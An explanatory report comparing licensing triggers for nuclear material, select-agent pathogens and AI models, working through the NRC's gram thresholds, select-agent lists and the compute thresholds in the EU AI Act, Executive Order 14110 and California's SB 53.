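# Material lists, compute thresholds and capability thresholds as triggers for licensing

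## What a licensing trigger is

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something the law otherwise forbids, and the holder must get it before acting. In the United States, for example, anyone who wants to acquire plutonium must first apply to a regulator, show how they will store and guard it, and wait for approval. Governments license reactors, medicines and work with dangerous germs because a fine afterwards would be a poor remedy for a contaminated town or an epidemic.

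Duties to report and to undergo audits can look similar to licensing on paper, but they work differently. A company with a duty to report goes ahead and tells the authority about its work. A company with a duty to undergo audits also goes ahead, and an outside examiner periodically checks whether it keeps to the rules or to its own published plan. If the regulator does nothing, a company that only has to report may carry on, whereas one that needs a licence must wait.

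A licence also applies to a particular act. Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model, releasing it and letting foreign customers use it are separate acts, and a law can require a licence for one but not the others.

Every licensing law needs a licensing trigger, which is the fact that, once true, makes permission from a regulator necessary. A law that required a licence for "dangerous research" would either cover every school laboratory or leave each laboratory to decide whether its own work was dangerous. A usable trigger is a fact that both the applicant and an inspector can establish, preferably before the work starts. Danger itself can seldom be established in this way, because no instrument measures the chance that a virus will escape or that somebody will use a piece of software to attack a hospital. Legislators instead choose a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in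 for the danger. A minimum driving age, for example, uses age as a proxy for judgement.

### Possession, computing work and measured ability

The oldest trigger compared here is possession of a listed item. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian holders of special nuclear material, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines as plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235. The Federal Select Agent Program uses a similar trigger for pathogens and toxins. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the program and keep a list of select agents, which laboratories may possess only after registration and approval.

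For nuclear weapons, the material list is a close proxy. The NRC's *Special Nuclear Material* explains that the material is only mildly radioactive but includes isotopes that, in concentrated form, could be the main ingredients of a nuclear explosive. Nobody can build a bomb without any of these isotopes. The rules also depend on quantity. Larger holdings of nuclear material face heavier security rules, and the select agent rules do not apply to a listed toxin below its exclusion amount.

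AI has no obvious equivalent of plutonium, and most legislators who have written rules for it have turned to the amount of computing that goes into a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic operation on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how the two connect. One Nvidia A100, a processor used for AI in data centres, has a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it can execute about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying that figure by the number of processors and the number of weeks gives roughly the training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train the model. Inference compute is the number of operations used to run the model after training, when it answers users' questions.

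A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26 FLOP and the European Union at 10^25, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Some laws also take company size into account. California, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

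The remaining kind of trigger is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which safeguards or duties apply. The level might be the ability to find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Somebody has to devise tests for that ability and decide which result counts as reaching it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of cyber ability to determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

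These facts become available at different times. An inspector can weigh uranium on delivery, and a company can estimate the compute of a training run before starting it. Developers can test a model's capabilities only once it is at least partly trained, so a capability threshold suits a licence to release a model better than a licence to train one. This is partly why Heim and Koessler rule out capability tests as a first filter. They propose that regulators use compute to identify the models that deserve a closer look, then capability tests to decide which safeguards each one needs.

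### Errors, lag and avoidance

Because a trigger relies on a proxy for danger, it can make two errors. It can cover harmless work, which takes up the applicant's time and money and the regulator's attention, and it can miss dangerous work. Heim and Koessler point out that a low compute threshold may cover too much and a high one too little. Moving a threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a proxy that tracks the danger more closely, but closer proxies, such as capability, are harder to measure.

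A trigger that worked well when it was adopted can also go wrong later because of regulatory lag, the time between a new danger appearing and the trigger covering it. For lists, the lag comes from the procedure for revising them. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* describes the revision that took effect in January 2025, which removed five agents, as the end of a multi-year process with public notices in 2020 and 2024. Adding a dangerous agent through the same process would leave it uncovered until the process ended.

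Compute thresholds can become outdated in a different way, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less training compute. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP one year may need much less a few years later. Heim and Koessler give this as a reason to lower a threshold over time. They also see reasons to raise one, for instance if experience shows that models just above the line pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brings in many small developers the rule was not meant to burden.

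Threshold avoidance means arranging work so that it stays just below a trigger. Unlike lag, it is deliberate, but intent is hard for outsiders to establish. For example, a laboratory may hold slightly less than a regulated amount because an experiment needs exactly that much.

Whether avoidance matters depends on the proxy. If staying under the threshold also limits the danger, avoiding the rule achieves roughly what the legislator wanted. Heim and Koessler argue that this is true of compute, because a developer who cuts training compute to escape a threshold will, with the same methods, get a weaker and so generally less risky model. The argument fails where the developer can recover the lost capability in ways the rule does not count, and much of the dispute over compute thresholds is about how much can be recovered this way.

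### Three near misses on one campus

Suppose a research campus in the United States has three tenants: a physics laboratory with 340 grams of uranium-235 in enriched fuel, a virology laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus which appears on no list, and a company that has just finished training an AI model with 9×10^25 FLOP. Each of these hypothetical tenants falls just outside a real regulatory line.

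The physics laboratory needs a licence because possession of special nuclear material is itself the trigger, whatever the purpose of the work. Its holding is below a higher threshold, which determines who issues the licence. Many states have taken over the licensing of small holdings from the NRC, but in those states the NRC still licenses holdings above 350 grams of uranium-235.

The rule suits uranium because an inspector can check the weight, and the laboratory cannot substitute an unlisted material that would serve a bomb-maker equally well. It also covers harmless work, since 340 grams is far less than a weapon needs. Its weakness is that it counts each organisation's holding separately. If another organisation nearby holds 340 grams under its own licence, neither holding crosses the threshold, but a thief who robbed both places would have 680 grams.

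Suppose the virology laboratory holds a virus that turned up in bats two years ago and that early experiments suggest could spread between people through the air. The laboratory does not have to register with the Federal Select Agent Program, because the program's trigger is a list of named agents and this virus is not on it. Funders' conditions and ordinary workplace safety law may still bind the laboratory, but neither amounts to permission to possess the virus, and federal regulators may not know that the samples exist. Meanwhile, a colleague in the same building has had to go through registration and approval to work on a vaccine with a well-understood bacterium that is listed. The list has therefore made both errors, missing a potentially dangerous virus and covering a well-understood bacterium, and the virus is missing because of regulatory lag rather than any attempt at evasion.

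The AI company's 9×10^25 FLOP is about 19 weeks of work for 25,000 A100 processors at their peak rate, which real training runs do not reach. Three more weeks would have taken the run past 10^26 FLOP. The total would be the same whether the company stopped because the model had stopped improving, because the money ran out, or because its lawyers asked it to.

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on which computation is counted. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on chosen examples or human feedback. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. If the company's 9×10^25 covers only pre-training, an extra 1 per cent leaves it under the American threshold, but an extra 14 per cent puts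 it just over, at about 1.03×10^26. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because outside firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly and nobody could keep a running total. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

The company's obligations also depend on where it offers the model. Its training run is below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois but nine times the EU threshold, so it must notify the European Commission and assess the risks if it offers the model in the EU.

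A compute trigger can identify expensive training runs before anyone has a model to misuse, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's ability as much as using five to twenty times the training compute. On those estimates, such improvements could let the company's model match one without them that was trained with well over 10^26 FLOP. A test of cyber ability might show that directly, but the federal testing framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so the company would decide whether to submit the model.

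### Permission to train a model, as of December 2026

The company would not have needed anyone's permission even if its run had lasted three weeks longer. The AI thresholds now in law trigger duties to report, to publish safety plans and, in Illinois, to undergo audits. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois begin in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. European law similarly requires notification, model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity.

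As of early December 2026, neither the US federal government, nor any US state, nor the European Union required a licence to train an AI model. The evidence for other countries is more limited. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese law that used training compute as one criterion for "critical AI", but the consequence they describe is heightened safety and security measures.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require companies to get government authorisation to develop advanced models. It was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, also still a bill, would instead require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

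The federal government has no licensing statute for AI models, but it has already moved some way towards requiring permission for access to them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice and disabled both models for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

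Both interventions concerned access to finished models, and neither gave the government a say over training. Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence to develop or release one. Even so, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The administration finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, and in mid-October Conner still listed which models it covers as an open question. Without published coverage criteria, a developer outside the arrangement will find it harder to avoid the framework deliberately, and cannot learn from any public text whether its next model is covered.

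## Rules that start from a list of nuclear materials and pathogens

Anyone can look up what the American rules on nuclear material and dangerous germs cover, often down to the gram, but a developer cannot look up which AI models the federal testing framework covers. Federal agencies publish their binding rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which has a continuously updated online edition, the eCFR. Title 10 contains the NRC's rules, and Title 42 contains the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rules on select agents.

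### Special nuclear material in law

The Atomic Energy Act defines special nuclear material as plutonium, uranium-233, enriched uranium and any other material that the NRC determines to be special nuclear material. The NRC can therefore add materials without a new act of Congress, but it says it has not done so, which leaves neptunium, for example, outside the definition.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. The definition of special nuclear material sets no minimum enrichment or weight, so it covers both ordinary power reactor fuel, usually enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapon-grade uranium. The eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (Title 10, Part 74) also includes anything artificially enriched by any of the listed materials, so a mixture containing added plutonium counts.

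Natural uranium and thorium belong to a separate legal class called source material. Most other regulated radioactive substances, such as the tritium used in fusion research, are byproduct material. Each class has its own licensing rules.

The definition is so wide that it puts a few grams in a university laboratory in the same class as several tonnes at a fuel factory. Other parts of Title 10 separate the two by quantity and enrichment.

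### The 350-gram line and the sum of fractions

Agreement States, which have taken over some licensing from the NRC, may license special nuclear material only in quantities too small to form a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. That amount depends on the material's shape and surroundings, which would make it an awkward legal test. The eCFR's *Critical mass*, section 150.11 of Title 10, sets fixed weight limits instead: 350 grams of uranium-235, 200 grams of uranium-233 or 200 grams of plutonium.

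Someone who holds more than one of these materials has to add them up as fractions. The holder divides the quantity of each material by its limit, and the sum of the results must not exceed 1. The regulation gives an example with 175 grams of uranium-235, 50 grams of uranium-233 and 50 grams of plutonium:

175/350 + 50/200 + 50/200 = 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1

The sum is exactly 1, which is within the limit, so a state may license this holding. One more gram of plutonium would raise the sum to 1.005, and the NRC would have to license the holding instead. If the rule limited each material separately, a laboratory could hold the full amount of all three, 750 grams in total, under a state licence. The campus physics laboratory with 340 grams of uranium-235 is at 0.97, and permission for six grams of plutonium would put it over the limit.

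The calculation uses the quantity that the holder is authorised to have at the site at any one time. A laboratory with a licence for 400 grams of uranium-235 is therefore above the threshold even when it holds none. Running down its stock before an inspection would not change that, although a laboratory can still stay below the threshold by applying for only 340 grams in the first place.

Holders of a state licence can still be subject to federal security rules. The eCFR's *Commission regulatory authority for physical protection* requires anyone in an Agreement State with more than 15 grams of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 (in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more) to meet the NRC's physical protection requirements. If the physics laboratory's fuel is that highly enriched, the state issues the licence, but the laboratory must guard the fuel according to the NRC's rules.

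### Security duties by quantity and enrichment

Accounting duties start once a licensee holds a gram of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium. The licensee must then report regularly on what it holds and notify the NRC within one hour of discovering a theft or loss. If it ships a gram or more to someone else, it must file a report by the end of the next working day. A licensee authorised to hold more than 350 grams must also take a physical inventory at least once a year, unless it already falls under one of the stricter accounting regimes.

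Part 74 also sorts larger holdings into categories. It first defines strategic special nuclear material, which means plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. The top category, a formula quantity, begins when the following sum reaches 5,000 grams:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

A holding of 5,000 grams of uranium-235 reaches it, and so does 2,000 grams of plutonium. Below a formula quantity come material of "moderate" and of "low strategic significance". For someone who holds only one kind of material, the eCFR text gives these limits:

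| Material held | Low strategic significance | Moderate strategic significance | Formula quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | over 15 g, up to 1,000 g | over 1,000 g, under 5,000 g | 5,000 g or more |
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | over 15 g, up to 500 g | over 500 g, under 2,000 g | 2,000 g or more |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 10% or more, but under 20% | over 1,000 g, under 10,000 g | 10,000 g or more | at no weight |
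| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to under 10% | 10,000 g or more | at no weight | at no weight |

A batch's category depends heavily on whether its enrichment reaches 20 per cent. A batch containing 5,000 grams of uranium-235 is a formula quantity at exactly 20 per cent enrichment. At 19.9 per cent, a batch with the same 5,000 grams is almost identical physically but falls two categories lower, to low strategic significance.

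Plutonium also counts for more at the higher thresholds. One gram of it equals one gram of uranium-235 at the 15-gram threshold, 1.75 grams in the calculation for state licences, 2 grams at the moderate threshold and 2.5 grams at the highest. These weights are conventions that let a licensing officer rank a mixed holding with a calculator, without estimating what a thief could do with it.

For some accounting duties, Part 74 uses a smoother measure, the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms of uranium at 5 per cent is 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 effective kilograms, and the same weight at 20 per cent is 100 × 0.2² = 4, so a fourfold rise in enrichment raises the measure sixteenfold. At 19.9 per cent the result is 3.96, so a licensee gains little by stopping just short of 20. There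 is still a threshold at one effective kilogram. With some exceptions, such as reactors, a licensee with more than that amount of low-category material needs an accounting system that the NRC has approved.

Part 73 of Title 10 covers physical protection against theft and sabotage, including guards, access control and cybersecurity. Its requirements depend on the same categories. A holder of low-category material must keep it in an area with controlled access, watch for intruders and have a plan for responding to them, while a holder of a formula quantity must have an armed response force.

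Part 73 also exempts special nuclear material from many of its protection rules if the material cannot be readily separated from other radioactive substances and gives off more than 100 rem an hour at three feet without shielding. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and an hour at that distance could make a person ill. Used reactor fuel is the usual example of exempt material. The exemption treats the radiation as a barrier to theft. That barrier weakens as the fuel ages, so the same material can come back under the rules decades later.

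Some of these requirements may soon change. In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed replacing prescriptive security rules with performance-based ones, which set the result a licensee must achieve and leave it more choice about how to achieve it. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, opposes much of the proposal but welcomes its stronger protection for fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent.

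The NRC has also proposed widening its exemptions from licensing. The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026) describes an October rulemaking that would let Energy Department contractors use nuclear material in certain off-site training without requesting an exemption each time. The article raises doubts about whether the NRC has a clear way to check who qualifies, since contractors would no longer file a request. The same rulemaking would replace the table of byproduct material quantities that need no licence with a table the NRC originally wrote to decide which containers need warning labels.

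### Reactors and fusion machines

A reactor needs a licence regardless of how much fuel it contains, because the Atomic Energy Act regulates "production facilities, and utilization facilities" as well as materials, and reactors are utilization facilities. A company that wants to build a power reactor applies under Part 50, Part 52 or Part 53 of Title 10. The NRC completed Part 53 in March 2026 with advanced designs in mind.

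The material list would be a poor guide to what can go wrong in a reactor. Low-enriched fuel cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment, but a reactor running on it builds up intensely radioactive waste products that an accident could spread over a wide area. The danger comes from the chain reaction, so the rules require a license for a machine that sustains one.

Radiant Industries, a company developing small reactors, faces both triggers. It has applied for a special nuclear material licence for a site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), that licence would let the company receive and store fresh fuel and load it into blocks. Later phases, which may include fuelling and testing the reactors, would need separate licensing. The NRC published a favourable environmental finding in November 2026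 but had not yet granted the first licence.

Fusion machines raised the question of what counts as a facility of this kind. They would generate power by combining hydrogen atoms into helium, whereas a conventional reactor splits heavy atoms. According to NS Energy's *Setting the Rules for Next-Decade Fusion Power*, the NRC's staff pointed out that fusion involves no plutonium or uranium-235, so it cannot produce the self-sustaining chain reaction by which the agency defines a fission reactor. The radioactive substances in fusion, chiefly tritium, normally count as byproduct material.

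In 2023 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered regulating fusion machines as utilization facilities, under the rules for byproduct material, or through a hybrid of the two. They chose the byproduct rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Proposes Regulatory Framework for Fusion* (2026). The agency published its proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), on 26 February 2026 and took comments until 27 May. It had planned to issue a final rule in October but does not appear to have done so by early December.

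The choice of class also affects who issues the licence, because Agreement States may license byproduct material but not reactors. Foley & Lardner's *From Patchwork to Framework* (2026) notes that fusion machines these states have already licensed would stay under state oversight. In June 2026 Tennessee became the first state with its own fusion machine regulations, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026).

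The NRC expected as early as 2009 that fusion would need its own rules, but it took about 17 years to propose them. In the meantime, developers worked under licenses that California, New York, Washington and Wisconsin issued for fusion research using existing powers. A broad fallback class can therefore cover a new technology years before specific rules exist, but the select agent rules have no such class for a new virus.

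Classifying by type of machine still leaves some judgement to the regulator. According to NS Energy, the plans for the fusion rulemaking included criteria for deciding whether a particular fusion system is a utilization facility after all.

### The select agent lists

The pathogen rules implement the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. The eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, which is Part 73 of Title 42 and unrelated to the nuclear security rules also numbered Part 73, contains two lists. The health list has 36 entries, including the Ebola viruses, the smallpox virus, the plague bacterium and the poison ricin. The overlap list has eight entries that can threaten people, animals or animal products, including the anthrax bacterium and Nipah virus. The Department of Agriculture keeps its own lists for animal diseases, such as foot-and-mouth disease,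 and for plant diseases.

An agent belongs on the health list if the Secretary of HHS determines that it has "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". The government makes this difficult judgement about danger when it writes the list, so a laboratory manager only has to know whether an organism in the laboratory is on it.

Registration is in effect a licence, because nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate, apart from limited exemptions. The certificate lasts at most three years and covers one physical location and specified agents and activities, so a laboratory must apply for an amendment before starting a new kind of work with an agent it already holds. The Attorney General checks the backgrounds of the applicant and the official responsible for compliance, though government agencies and public universities are exempt from the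 check on the institution itself. Everyone with access to an agent also needs individual approval.

The most dangerous agents on the lists form a group called Tier 1, which accounts for 13 of the 44 entries on the health and overlap lists. A revision that took effect in January 2025 added Nipah virus to the group. A laboratory with a Tier 1 agent must assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access and continue to monitor them afterwards. It also needs at least three security barriers, and if police or security staff cannot respond within 15 minutes, the barriers must delay intruders until help arrives. The rules for the smallpox virus are stricter and require, for example, a Top Secret clearance for anyone who handles it without an escort.

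Security duties for nuclear material increase with its weight, while those for pathogens depend on which agent a laboratory holds. The rules set no minimum quantity for a listed virus or bacterium because it can multiply, so a laboratory with a small amount today could have much more next week.

### Toxins, weakened strains and genetic material

Toxins do not multiply, and the rules do set weights for them. The exclusion amount is 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxins, 1,000 milligrams for ricin and 10,000 milligrams for T-2 toxin, which moulds produce. These amounts apply to the total controlled by one principal investigator (the scientist who directs a project), physician, veterinarian, manufacturer or distributor. A university's combined stock could therefore exceed the exclusion amount without anyone having to register, if no single investigator's share does.

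Regulators can change the amounts as well as the list. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, the January 2025 revision raised the exclusion amount for conotoxins, a family of paralysing poisons found in cone snail venom, from 100 to 200 milligrams. An investigator with 150 milligrams had to be registered before the change but not afterwards.

Two provisions limit what a holder gains by staying below an exclusion amount. Anyone who passes on a small quantity of toxin must first check and record the recipient's identity and legitimate need for it, and must report suspicious activity. A laboratory that has registered for a toxin must follow the full rules however much it currently holds. Like the nuclear rule on authorised quantities, this keeps a registered holder under regulation as its stock rises and falls.

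Genetically modified forms of listed agents also remain on the list, so a laboratory cannot avoid registration by changing a few genes. The list defines conotoxins by a general pattern of amino acids, which covers close variants as well as the known toxins.

Some altered agents are much safer than the original, however, and a laboratory can ask HHS to exclude a weakened strain from the rules. The written request must include scientific evidence that the strain poses no severe threat. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* lists excluded strains of agents as dangerous as Ebolavirus and the plague bacterium. If somebody restores or enhances a strain's ability to cause disease, the rules apply again.

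An exclusion takes effect as soon as HHS notifies the applicant, but adding an agent requires revising the published list, which is slow. HHS can therefore stop regulating a harmless weakened strain faster than it can start regulating a dangerous agent that the list omits.

The rules cover some genetic material as well as the viruses and toxins themselves. They include nucleic acids (the molecules that carry genetic information) that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. They also include engineered nucleic acids that encode the toxic form of a listed toxin, if a cell or a laboratory system could use them to make it.

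The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of SARS‑CoV/SARS‑CoV-2 Chimeric Viruses* explains how officials apply the first of these provisions to viruses that combine material from the original SARS virus and the virus that causes Covid-19. They regulate the form of the genome that is an immediate precursor to the virus, but not forms that are further steps away. This gives laboratories a definite answer but excludes material that carries the same information.

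### Experiments that need their own approval

Section 73.13 of the select agent rules prohibits even registered entities from conducting three kinds of experiment, or possessing the products, unless HHS has approved a written request. The first is deliberately transferring drug resistance to a select agent that is not known to acquire it naturally, if the resistance could make the disease harder to control. The second is building DNA that contains the genes for select toxins deadly in extremely small doses. The third is creating viruses that combine SARS-CoV-2 with the genetic factors that make the original SARS virus dangerous.

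Here the licensing trigger is an act, so an approved laboratory with an approved agent must still wait for permission before doing something new with that agent. The danger of an experiment often lies in its product, which may not yet exist when the laboratory applies. A list of organisms can cover that product only if somebody has described it in advance. For example, SARS-CoV-2 is not a select agent, but the health list includes viruses that result from deliberately adding SARS virulence factors to it.

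The approach works only for experiments that somebody has foreseen. A laboratory does not need permission under the health and overlap lists or section 73.13 to make an unlisted animal virus more transmissible between people, although funders and other authorities may require it.

### What an inspector can check

Material lists give inspectors facts they can check on site. HHS may inspect a registered site without notice and copy its records. The laboratory must keep an inventory of the agents in long-term storage, including where each is stored and who moved it, and a similar inventory of toxins by weight. An inspector can compare the labels in the freezer with the certificate and the inventory without first deciding whether the research is dangerous. The inventory is less informative for living agents than for toxins, because a full set of tubes does not prove that nobody has grown more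 from one of them.

Nuclear accounting is more exact. Licensees calculate an inventory difference, which is what the records say should be there minus what a physical count finds:

inventory difference = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

If a plant starts with 10,000 grams of uranium-235, receives 2,000 and ships 1,500, its books show 10,500. If it then counts 10,480, the missing 20 grams could be due to theft, residue in the equipment or measurement error. Such errors add up in large plants, so Part 74 uses statistical tests to decide which differences a licensee must resolve. For licensees that process low-category material, the permitted measurement uncertainty can be several kilograms of uranium-235. A regulator can therefore determine with certainty whether a plant needs a licence, but can only judge how likely it is that all of the material is still there.

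Whether the rules apply also depends on the holder knowing what it has. Some exclusions, such as the one for the less dangerous group of monkeypox viruses, apply only if the laboratory can show that its sample belongs to the excluded group. If a hospital laboratory discovers through a routine test that a patient's sample contains plague bacteria, the rules do not treat this as unlawful possession. The laboratory must report the finding immediately, secure the sample, and normally transfer or destroy it within seven days.

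In most other cases the holder knows what it intends to acquire, so the regulator can act early. HHS may inspect the premises and records before issuing a certificate, and it can refuse one before the applicant obtains any of the agent.

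## Rules that start from compute, company size or measured capability

An AI developer has to calculate its training compute, unlike a fuel plant, which can weigh its uranium. Most AI laws, and most of the AI bills in Congress, set a fixed threshold for that total.

### One training run, counted

Suppose a company trains a model on 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. The Nvidia H100, the successor to the A100, has roughly that speed when it works with 16-bit numbers. No chip stays at its peak for months, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers call the share of the peak that they actually get the utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation:

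25,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 10^19 FLOP/s

10^19 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64×10^23 FLOP a day

8.64×10^23 × 90 days ≈ 7.8×10^25 FLOP

The run passes the European threshold of 10^25 on day 12. After 90 days it is still below the American threshold of 10^26, which it would pass on day 116.

These dates depend heavily on utilisation. The same chips need about 154 days to reach 10^26 at 30 per cent utilisation and about 93 days at 50 per cent. A 90-day run ends above the American threshold if utilisation averages more than about 51 per cent. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the dates of the run would therefore still need the company's logs to tell whether the model had exceeded the threshold.

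Work after the main run also adds to the total. A company that stops on day 90 has 2.2×10^25 FLOP left before it reaches 10^26, or about 26 more days on the same chips. This margin equals 29 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, twice the largest share that Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024. The company could use it up through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score, or through repeated updates after release.

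### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act uses capability as the legal test and training compute as evidence of it. Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in a stricter class, called models "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

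The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. For the 25,000-chip run, the notification could be due before training starts, since a company has to reserve its chips in advance. With the notification, the company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

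The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the stricter class, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on criteria such as the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. A company that stops at 9.9×10^24 therefore avoids the presumption but may still face the duties. The threshold mainly shifts the burden of proof from the Commission, which must show that a model below it belongs in the stricter class, to the company, which must show that a model above it is safe enough to leave out.

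Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 90-day model, that is about 2.6×10^25 FLOP.

The Commission may raise or lower the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. Under the Act, better algorithms and more efficient hardware are reasons for a change. The Commission has had this power since the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but it has not changed the figure.

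### How 10^26 became the American figure

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy. Companies that trained a model above that threshold, or intended to, had to report to the federal government on the training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests.

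The order had two further triggers. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power, even if they had trained nothing on it. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had fast network connections and could theoretically reach 10^20 FLOP/s. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. The 25,000 chips in the example reach only a quarter of that rate, so the company would have had to report its training run but not its data centre.

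The Commerce Secretary could update all these figures without approval from Congress. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds but raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump was able to revoke the order, and the thresholds with it, on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

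### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature wrote the figure into law in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

The term "frontier developer" includes a company that has started training such a model and intends to use that much compute. The 25,000-chip company is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training if it plans a run of 116 days or more. If it plans a 90-day run and later decides to extend it to at least 116 days, it becomes one when it changes the plan. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's very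 large model is not covered.

Every frontier developer in California must publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, has heavier duties. It must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

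Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a rich parent company from avoiding the heavier duties by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. But a new company that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing could train a model using well over 10^26 operations and still face only the lighter duties.

During drafting, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that earlier drafts would also have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

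The department must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and further ones every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Compute and revenue meet these criteria better than capability does. The department must also take account of federal thresholds. The legislators acknowledged in the Act's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law.

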